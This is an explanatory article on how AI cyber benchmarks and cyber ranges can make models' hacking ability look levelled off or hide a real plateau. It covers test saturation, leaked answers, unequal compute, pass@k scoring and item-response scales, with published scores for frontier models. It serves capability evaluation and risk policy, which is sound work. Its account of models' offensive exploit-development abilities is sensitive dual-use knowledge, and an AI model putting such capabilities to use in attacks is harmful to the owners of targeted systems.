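# How AI cyber evaluations can fake or hide a plateau in hacking ability

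## What does it mean for AI hacking ability to level off?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Governments use the results to judge how dangerous a new model is, and AI companies use them to decide what safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, compared its members' safety policies and found that they typically call for extra precautions when a model would let people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, or when it could run a whole attack with no human help.

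The same scores are used to compare rival developers' models. If a competitor's best model is a year behind in general ability, it may also be a year behind in hacking, or all good models may hack about equally well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and a trailing model is less capable because it is older, smaller or from a lagging developer. If hacking ability levels off below the frontier, withholding the newest model provides little protection, since attackers can do nearly as much with a trailing one. If ability keeps climbing, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that these models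 lag by four to seven months.

Whether AI hacking ability is leveling off already matters for policy. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework covers cyber risk reviews of certain closed frontier models and has reportedly left out open-weight ones so far. That exclusion is defensible if each generation hacks much better than the last, but hard to justify if trailing models are about as good.

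A plateau is a real levelling off, where more capable models gain little further hacking ability or usefulness. A false plateau is an apparent levelling off caused by the test rather than the models. A hidden plateau is a real one that goes unnoticed because the test makes newer models look more improved than they are.

### Three claims behind one word

Arguments about plateaus often depend on what "saturated" means. It can mean that a test is too easy to measure further improvement, that the models' ability has stopped rising, or that extra ability no longer helps an attacker. Any of these can be true without the others.

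When scores level off because they have no room left to rise, the limit is in the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score that seems achievable. That score can be below 100%, since some tasks have faulty instructions. If the top scores are close together but far from that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. The cause could then be a limit of the models, noise in the scores, or a test too coarse to register a difference.

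Akhtar and colleagues treat scores as too close to tell apart unless the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth best's, s₅, exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. The usual standard error is √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n], where n is the number of tasks. Many hacking tests have few tasks, so the gap has to be large. With 40 tasks, scores of 95% and 85% count as tied, because the gap would have to be about 13 points. For scores around 50%, it would have to be about 22. Their version replaces n with its square root, to keep very large benchmarks from swamping their sample, and that widens the margins further. Models can therefore look level on a small test well before any of them nears the top score.

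Reliable estimates of a test's true ceiling are rare, so the saturation index uses the best score so far instead. A test where five models all score around 30% can therefore rate as highly on the index as one where five models all score around 95%. Clustered scores alone don't show whether the test can no longer measure improvement or the models have stopped improving.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described an industry redesigning its evaluations while US federal agencies faced a 1 August deadline for a classified testing process. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm had decided by late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so he has some commercial interest in that claim. But he was saying that the tests had fallen behind the models, which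 is nearly the opposite of saying that the models had stopped improving.

To show that hacking ability itself has stopped rising, an evaluator needs a test on which higher scores are still possible but stronger models don't achieve them. The latest evidence of this kind suggests that ability is still rising at the frontier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a hardened simulated network that two OpenAI models broke into in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This result doesn't show whether ability has leveled off among models behind the frontier.

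The claim about usefulness is about attackers. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most hacking puzzles, and that opportunistic criminals succeed often enough with flaws that have been public for years. They therefore have little reason to ask a model for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If he is right, a model could double its score at finding zero-days with very little effect on everyday crime. But he would expect criminals to adopt AI quickly if it became good enough to carry out an entire attack. His argument is also weaker for states and for well-defended targets, and several companies' policies single out the latter.

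Most hacking tests measure a model working alone, so they can't show how much it would help a human attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) points out that AISI did not measure this for the models that solved Zero Energy. Researchers measure it with controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others use ordinary tools such as a search engine.

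### The kinds of test

Early cyber evaluations were multiple-choice quizzes. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes how testers then borrowed from hacking competitions and have since moved towards long scenarios modelled on real attacks.

The competition puzzle is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF. The model has to recover a secret string, the flag, from a target system, and a computer can check the answer immediately. CTF tasks are easy to repeat across many models, which is why so many published trends rest on them. They are also artificial, because the model knows there is a flag to find, while a real intruder may not know whether there is a way in. The best-known public set is Cybench, which has 40 tasks from four competitions. Scores on it rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security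 Tasks*, and have since nearly reached the maximum.

Exploit-development benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into something an attacker can use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates this skill from finding the weakness. The model receives a description of the weakness and has to exploit it, but the benchmarks differ in how much it must achieve. In CyberGym, which is built from 1,507 past flaws, the model only has to make the program crash in the right way. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and grades each attempt on a scale of 16 capabilities, up to running code of the attacker's choice. Two models that both cause crashes reliably would tie on a crash test but could still score far apart on ExploitBench.

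A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must complete a long chain of attack steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Ranges test planning and persistence as well as technical skill, so it can be hard to tell which of these was lacking when a model stalls. Most ranges have no defenders and contain a planted route to the goal. The range Zero Energy has no planted route.

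Searching for unknown flaws in real software comes closest to what defenders and attackers do, but it is also the hardest task to score because nobody knows how many flaws are left to find. Epoch AI could not identify a benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. It looked instead at how many newly recorded vulnerabilities came from organisations using the newest models. That number rises when models get better, but also when people spend more money looking.

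### Who runs the tests

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The two sometimes work together, as in their July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published. CAISI is also trying to standardise how AI models are evaluated. In January 2026 it released a draft guide for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on the grounds that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

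Developers test their own models and publish many of the scores in release documents. They choose the settings and have a stake in the result, but it isn't obvious whether they would prefer a high or low score, because a high score advertises the model and also suggests that it is dangerous. Irregular, a private testing lab, builds evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Many of its tasks are private, which makes leaks less likely but outside checking harder.

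Epoch AI, a research group, mostly combines other people's results. For its cyber index, it pooled about fifteen benchmarks, taking scores from developers' documents and public leaderboards and sometimes reading them off published charts. The results of such an index depend on the settings the original testers chose.

### What goes into a score

A score depends on the model, the scaffold, the token budget, the tasks and the scoring rule, so it can change even when the model stays the same. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, which is a measure of the compute it is allowed. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, it gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and reported the average success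 rate.

One model name can cover versions with different abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, existed as an early internal version and a much stronger one that partner companies received in April 2026. Epoch AI thinks people disagree about how far Mythos Preview led its rivals partly because they are comparing different versions. Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. AISI and CAISI therefore tested the closed American models in the Kimi K3 comparison with system-level safeguards switched off.

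Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, through tools, prompts, compute and repeated tries. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard way of doing this, which makes their results hard to compare. Compute is the easiest of these to quantify. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if a model's success rate is still rising when it reaches its token limit, the score is only a lower bound on its ability.

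The mix of tasks limits how much an improvement can raise the overall score. Only eight of those 70 AISI tasks are at expert level, so a model that went from solving none of them to solving all eight, with no other improvement, would gain about 11 percentage points overall.

Scoring rules can distort results as much as any other part of an evaluation, and readers seldom check them. Results are usually reported as pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task and another has a 20% chance, with each attempt independent. They score 50% and 20% at pass@1, but almost 100% and 93% at pass@12, a rule that OpenAI has used for CTF tasks. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 7, although neither model has changed.

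All-or-nothing scoring on long chains of steps widens the measured gap between models. Take a 32-step cyber range where a failed step ends the run. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish about 52% of its runs, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish about 19%. If the evaluator reports average steps completed instead, the two models score about 23 and 15, a much smaller proportional gap.

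### Four sources of error

The ways tests mislead about a plateau fall into four groups. In the table, a "writeup" is a published explanation of how a CTF task was solved, often including the flag. "Contamination" is access to a task's answer, either through training data or by finding it during the test.

| Source of error | How it can produce a false plateau | How it can produce a hidden plateau |
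|---|---|---|
| Tests that are too easy | Good and excellent models all score near the top, and the gap between them disappears | Testers bring in new tasks because older models fail them, so the newest model appears to leap |
| Answers that leak | A trailing model repeats flags from writeups and draws level without the skill | Newer models have seen more writeups, so scores grow where ability hardly does |
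| Unequal tools and compute | A small token budget cuts every model short and costs the newest ones most | The newest model gets a better scaffold, more tokens or more attempts than its predecessors had |
| Unrealistic targets | A weakly defended network lets average models through as readily as the best | With no defenders watching, newer models gain from noisy persistence that would fail on a guarded network |

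An easy test can help to hide a plateau when a harder one replaces it. If the new test includes only tasks that last year's models fail, those models start near zero by construction, and a modest improvement in the next model can look like a breakthrough. Some of this is unavoidable, since a test that every model passes is no use, but the size of the first jump on a new test deserves some suspicion.

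Several of these errors can affect the same comparison, sometimes in opposite directions. A new model may have seen more of the answers than its predecessor and also run out of tokens on the hardest tasks, so contamination raises its score while the token limit lowers it. The two errors could roughly cancel, leaving the measured trend about right by luck. Correcting only one, say by using fresh tasks but keeping the old token limit, could then make the comparison less accurate.

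## How does a test that is too easy make unequal models look equal?

A test that is too easy gives good and excellent models similar scores near the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose model A has ten times the odds of model B on every task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If B solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, A's are 10 to 1, and A solves about 91%. For any success rate p for B, A's success rate is 10p / (1 + 9p).

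| Test | B solves | A solves | Gap on 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too hard | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4 tasks |
| Hard | 5% | 34% | 12 tasks |
| Well matched | 24% | 76% | 21 tasks |
| Fairly easy | 50% | 91% | 16 tasks |
| Easy | 80% | 98% | 7 tasks |
| Far too easy | 95% | 99.5% | 1.8 tasks |

A is ahead of B in ability by the same amount in every row, but the gap between their scores changes. It peaks at 52 percentage points, when A's score is as far above 50% as B's is below it, and nearly vanishes on the easiest and hardest tests. On the easiest test, the models are less than two tasks apart, a difference that luck could easily produce. B would get a perfect score on that test in about one run in eight.

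Counting failures can reveal the gap between the models, since B fails ten times as often as A (5% against 0.5%), but only if every failure is due to the model. If two of the 40 tasks are broken and nobody can solve them, B fails about 10% of the test and A about 5.5%, so B appears to fail less than twice as often as A.

Tests that are too hard also hide the difference between models. With success rates of 0.1% and 1% on 40 tasks, the most likely result is that both models score zero. This floor effect can make steady progress look sudden. If a model starts at 0.1% and each new version multiplies its odds of success by ten, the scores run 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Someone looking at the chart would probably see stagnation, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, although the odds grew by the same factor each time. AISI's *Are AI evaluations keeping pace with agent performance on cyber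 tasks?* reports that scores on one set of hard tasks from the testing lab Irregular have already risen from near zero to roughly 60%.

The percentage scale shrinks the gap between any two models when their scores are near 0% or 100%. This happens even though real models have different strong and weak skills, so the odds ratio between them varies from task to task.

### Cybench runs out of room

Scores on Cybench have followed most of that curve. Irregular recorded a climb from 10% to 82% up to November 2025. *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, continues the series with single-attempt scores. Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints,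 so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The step from 89% to 96% triples the odds of success, just as a step from 10% to 25% would, but it looks like progress slowing down because the gain in percentage points is smaller.

Sources disagree about how Opus 4.6 got its perfect score. AI World describes it as a pass@30 result, meaning the model had to solve each task only once in 30 attempts. A model with a 10% chance on every attempt would score about 96% under that rule. The chart in the Mythos Preview system card instead gives 100% as the single-attempt rate, from 30 attempts per task, which is a far stronger result. The system card is the better evidence because it comes from the developer.

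Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about what frontier models can do. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called the test saturated when it released Opus 4.6. Some of the tasks had looked hard enough to keep the test useful for longer, since the hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours.

A perfect score only sets a lower limit on ability. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, but on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws, they scored 67% and 83%, according to the same summary's *CyberGym* page. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, found a much larger gap. It gave models 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, with two hours to turn each flaw into an attack that ran code without permission. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview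 on 157, about twelve times the odds of success. Exploiting flaws in large programs isn't the same skill as solving competition puzzles, so even a harder Cybench might not have shown a gap that wide. Still, it would have been badly wrong to infer from the two perfect Cybench scores that hacking ability was levelling off.

Cybench can still show that weaker models are behind, even though the strongest models have saturated it. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, solved between 17% and 27% of the tasks even with ten attempts at each, which is good evidence that they are far behind the frontier. But if a weaker model also scores close to 100%, it may have caught up, or the test may lack tasks hard enough to reveal the remaining gap.

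Some of the lost information survives in the transcripts, which record how each model approached its tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether it can be recovered. The researchers chose tasks that the three best models of the previous six months had all solved. An AI judge then compared new models' successful transcripts with those of older models of known ability, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict how the new models would do on harder tasks. The scores could not distinguish the models in these comparisons because every transcript was a success.

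Across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. In cybersecurity, where the researchers used Cybench and a similar set of tasks, the error roughly quadrupled when they hid the models' use of tools. So two models that both find the flag may still differ visibly in how they work. But the method isn't reliable enough to replace harder tests. The cybersecurity results cover only two six-month periods, and in other fields the judges underrated the first models trained to reason at length, because nothing in the older transcripts resembled them.

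### Ceilings below 100%

A model that scores 83% on CyberGym may have little room left to improve. A model passes a CyberGym task if it makes a program crash through one particular flaw. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest reachable score.

It suspects that the real ceiling is lower still. The instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use the flaw described, and Anthropic has reported that frontier models cause some kind of crash at least 95% of the time. A model that crashes the program through a different flaw fails the task, although it has shown much the same skill. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, describes other failures that had little to do with ability, including crash reports that didn't match the expected ones and tasks whose description,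 patch and reference answer disagreed.

Later scores are consistent with a lower ceiling but don't prove there is one. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from August, lists 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the best CyberGym result it found, almost the same as Mythos Preview's 83% in April. Both models may have reached the same ceiling, or they may be about equally good. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which left more room for higher scores at the time.

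ExploitGym's ceiling has a different cause. Its builders didn't restrict it to flaws that are known to let an attacker run code, and plenty of software flaws can crash a program and do nothing worse. They told Epoch AI privately that they think 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the default setting, which switches standard defences off. This changes how the scores read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 42.4% for that model and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If about 65% of the tasks are solvable, GPT-6 Astra has already done roughly two-thirds of what any model could do. (OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks, so the solvable share may have shifted a little.)

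Epoch AI found in June 2026 that its results hardly changed when it assumed different ceilings for ExploitGym scores, as long as the ceiling was at least 50%. The best model at the time had solved 17% of the tasks. The exact ceiling matters more as scores approach it, and nobody has published a list of which tasks have exploitable flaws.

A faulty grader can also lower the highest score a model can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this problem on SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in two browser JavaScript engines. The public grading program was not reliable enough at judging whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited scores. OpenAI replaced the program with an AI grader that examines each attempt, and it reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. Fixes like this raise the achievable score somewhat, but they make scores from before and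 after the fix no longer comparable.

### Did GPT-5.5 match Mythos Preview?

These problems became part of a public argument in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability and limited access to selected partners. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found the two models almost level, with GPT-5.5 averaging 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

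The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than Mythos on the expert tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's broader interpretation that the recent gains went beyond a single family of models. But the sceptical essay *How good is Mythos?* called the two models "clearly tied on all evaluations", including AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. If that was right, Anthropic's Mythos was much less exceptional than its restricted release suggested.

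The version of Mythos Preview that was tested explains the tie on expert tasks better than an easy test does, because scores around 70% are not obviously near a ceiling. AISI's first results came from a checkpoint (saved state) partway through the model's development, not from the stronger April version. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the early checkpoint also produced Mythos Preview's unremarkable score on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test of defensive skills that the sceptics had cited. Epoch AI agrees that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so the people who called the models equal had read those results correctly.

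Tests that were too easy account for another part of the confusion. On CyberGym, even the April version of Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks that many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were too close to saturation to show the difference. AISI's set of short, self-contained tasks had the same problem among its longest tasks. Six of them would take a human expert more than eight hours, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

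Then AISI got a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and ran it on its cyber ranges. The new checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

Commentators have relied rather heavily on the six-to-three result. If two equally good models together succeed in nine of twenty attempts, chance alone produces a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result points the same way and makes luck less plausible, but the ranges alone would not settle the matter.

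New exploit benchmarks also showed a gap, but its size varied. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead. On ExploitGym, it solved 157 tasks (17%) to GPT-5.5's 120 (13%), though GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. Both models were far below ExploitGym's maximum score, so saturation can't explain the modest gap there. Epoch AI, which combined these results with others in an index, concluded that the April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. That seems right on balance, but "much better" depends heavily on the tests with the hardest targets.

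### ExploitBench lasts less than four months

ExploitBench came out of this argument. David Brumley, one of its two creators, wrote for his employer, the security company Bugcrowd, that people kept asking him whether Mythos was overhyped and he wanted data before answering. Anthropic wanted harder tests too. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it knew of no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. It had relied on having the model look for unknown flaws and attack them, which makes an impressive demonstration but doesn't produce a score that others can compare.

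In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to tests that count a crash as a successful attack, so they arranged their benchmark's 16 capabilities in five tiers. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control of memory inside the engine's sandbox (a walled-off area meant to contain damage), extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally run code of its choosing.

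The test is meant to be realistic, so the engine's normal defences stay on and the model sees the patch that fixed the flaw, as an attacker would after an update. Programs check every capability using random values that change each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success or repeating a stored answer. Each model gets three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw, and the headline result counts anything it achieved in any run.

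The table covers five of the nine models Lee and Brumley tested. It shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control beyond it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
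| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same runs support opposite conclusions, depending on which column a reader picks. In the first column, all nine models scored between 38 and 41, so a small, cheap model looks as good as the best one. In the last column, eight of the nine scored zero, so GPT-5.5 looks no better than Haiku 4.5. The middle columns separate the models properly.

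The table also shows that the ratio between the two models' odds isn't constant, as the worked example assumed. Mythos Preview's odds were about five times GPT-5.5's for triggering a flaw, about 13 times for gaining control inside the sandbox, and about 20 times for getting beyond it. These ratios are rough, because they come from small counts and the best of three runs. But they suggest that a test based on crashes understates the lead for two reasons. It narrows the gap between the scores, and it measures a skill on which the models are actually closer.

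ExploitBench was hard when Lee and Brumley published it on 15 May 2026, but less than four months later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. According to the system card, it did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI allowed five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and gave full marks for a flaw if the model ran its own code in any attempt. A perfect score therefore means that the model did this at least once for every flaw.

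OpenAI's comparison figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 78.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is at 70%. The August survey put both models at about 70%. OpenAI had since changed its scoring rule and test infrastructure, which it acknowledges raised scores slightly, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol improved.

A result of 100% against 78.5% can't show how far ahead GPT-6 Astra is, because no model could beat GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 21.5 points. OpenAI also suspects that GPT-6 Astra's memory of old flaws inflated its score, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits on its attempts. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about eleven times GPT-5.6 Sol's, or five times with the looser limits.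 Some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, so nobody yet knows the highest possible score on the new test.

Other tests also became saturated. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it stopped using its internal CTF tasks and CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications, for this reason. It had used these tests to decide whether a model reached the "High" level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

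Testing at several levels of difficulty can reveal differences that an easy test hides. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that range from short exercises to attacks on real, up-to-date products. On the short exercises, average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, which looks like a modest improvement. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" group, so those results don't show which is better.

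But it is hard to choose the right difficulty in advance. Irregular sorted FrontierCyber's challenges by expected difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% of the same groups. The success rate rose most on the Easy challenges, by 49 percentage points, while a benchmark made up only of Medium challenges would have shown a rise of 15 points.

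Irregular's short exercises also include a group on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, so the exercises were not obviously too easy or too hard to separate the models, and the two may really be equally good at evasion. But the 22 short exercises cover three skills, so the evasion averages are based on a small number of tasks.

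## Can combined scales and time horizons see past the ceiling?

No single test suits both weak and strong models, so evaluators combine tests of different difficulty into one scale. They usually use item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. If one student takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one, you can compare their marks only if you know how hard the questions were. IRT estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from the record of who got which questions right.

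CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, sets out the simplest version. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73%, and three units to 95%. The evaluator starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, and software finds the abilities and difficulties whose predicted chances best fit those results.

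Because only differences matter, the scale has no natural zero or unit. CAISI uses the convention of chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. A given lead multiplies a model's odds by the same factor on every task. The earlier example of models A and B also assumed this, so A would be 400 points above B in every row of that table, however small the gap between their scores. In May 2026 CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 on its general scale, which covers five fields including cyber. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means it has about 14 times the odds of success.

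### How overlapping tests link models

Suppose an old model, C, solves half of an old test, a newer model, B, solves 91%, and the newest, A, solves everything. On a new, harder test, C solves nothing, B solves 5% and A solves 34%. Neither test alone can measure the gap between A and C. But B's odds of solving a task are about ten times C's on the old test, and A's are about ten times B's on the new one. A's odds should therefore be about 100 times C's, which is a lead of roughly 800 points on an Elo scale.

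The old test is still useful, even though A has saturated it, because it determines the distance between B and C. CAISI's cyber ratings still include results from Cybench and CVE-Bench, alongside ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult CTF tasks. The formula can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set.

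The link between A and C is only as reliable as the results for B. Two tests can't be linked if no model has informative scores on both, and errors add up as the chain gets longer. A model with few results is also hard to place on the scale. CAISI rated Kimi K3 from ExploitBench alone, so it gave the model a wider margin of error than others.

Tasks that a model nearly always solves add very little information about its ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the information in one task, a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success and a is how sharply the task separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. If a is 1, a task that the model solves half the time provides 0.25 units of information, about fifty times as much as the 0.005 units from a task it solves 99.5% of the time.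 If every model passes a task, or every model fails it, its difficulty has no finite estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such tasks before fitting.

### One number for several skills

CAISI's version leaves out the factor a, so it assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks, which measure behavior such as refusing harmful requests, and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, sharpness varied by a factor of about ten. CAISI says it chose the simpler formula because it is easy to use and predicts results well. Both claims could be right, since a formula can predict well on average and still get particular gaps wrong.

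Irregular's results for two OpenAI models show how much a gap can depend on the tasks. The table converts them to CAISI's scale. FrontierCyber uses real products, and CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios.

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio of odds | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 | 410 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 | 155 |
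| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 | 200 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 | 235 |

If the simple formula held and the tasks within each group were about equally hard, the last column would be roughly constant. Some of the variation may come from the mix of tasks, because a group with many near-impossible tasks lowers both averages. But a combined rating gives only one lead, and its size depends on how many tasks of each kind are in the pool.

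CAISI's figures for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the two models in the spring dispute, have the same problem. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench to GPT-5.5's 41%, a lead of about 115 points. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66%, or about 40 points, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview would be clearly ahead in a pool of mostly exploit tasks, but might not be in a pool of mostly CTF tasks.

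The small number of models is another weakness. CAISI fitted the general chart in its GLM-5.2 report to 35 models, whereas exam boards have thousands of students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions. The tools that can handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when their abilities were unevenly spread, for example in clusters. A plateau would produce such a cluster, so the ranking of similar models deserves less trust than a large gap between generations.

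I don't think any of this favours going back to plain averages, which also depend on the mix of tasks and don't show it.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, argue that explicit statistical models make benchmark results more accurate and reliable, partly by estimating how difficult each task is.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Evaluators often publish only a model's average score, not its result on each task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to work with averages. Their formula is

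score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the ability at which a model scores 50% on the benchmark, and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low α, because models become able to solve its tasks gradually. The researchers fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The units are again arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's general index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two.

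In June 2026 Epoch AI applied a modified version to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but their intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is very uncertain.

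The result also depends on the ceilings Epoch AI assumed, because it rescales some benchmarks so that the highest score it thinks possible counts as 100%. For CyberGym it used a ceiling of 95%, which may be too high. In Epoch AI's data, Opus 4.6 scored 74%, a later figure than the 67% in Anthropic's Mythos Preview results. Mythos Preview scored 83%. Its odds of success are about twice those of Opus 4.6 with a ceiling of 95%, but about six times as high with a ceiling of 85%, because 83 out of 85 is almost a perfect score.

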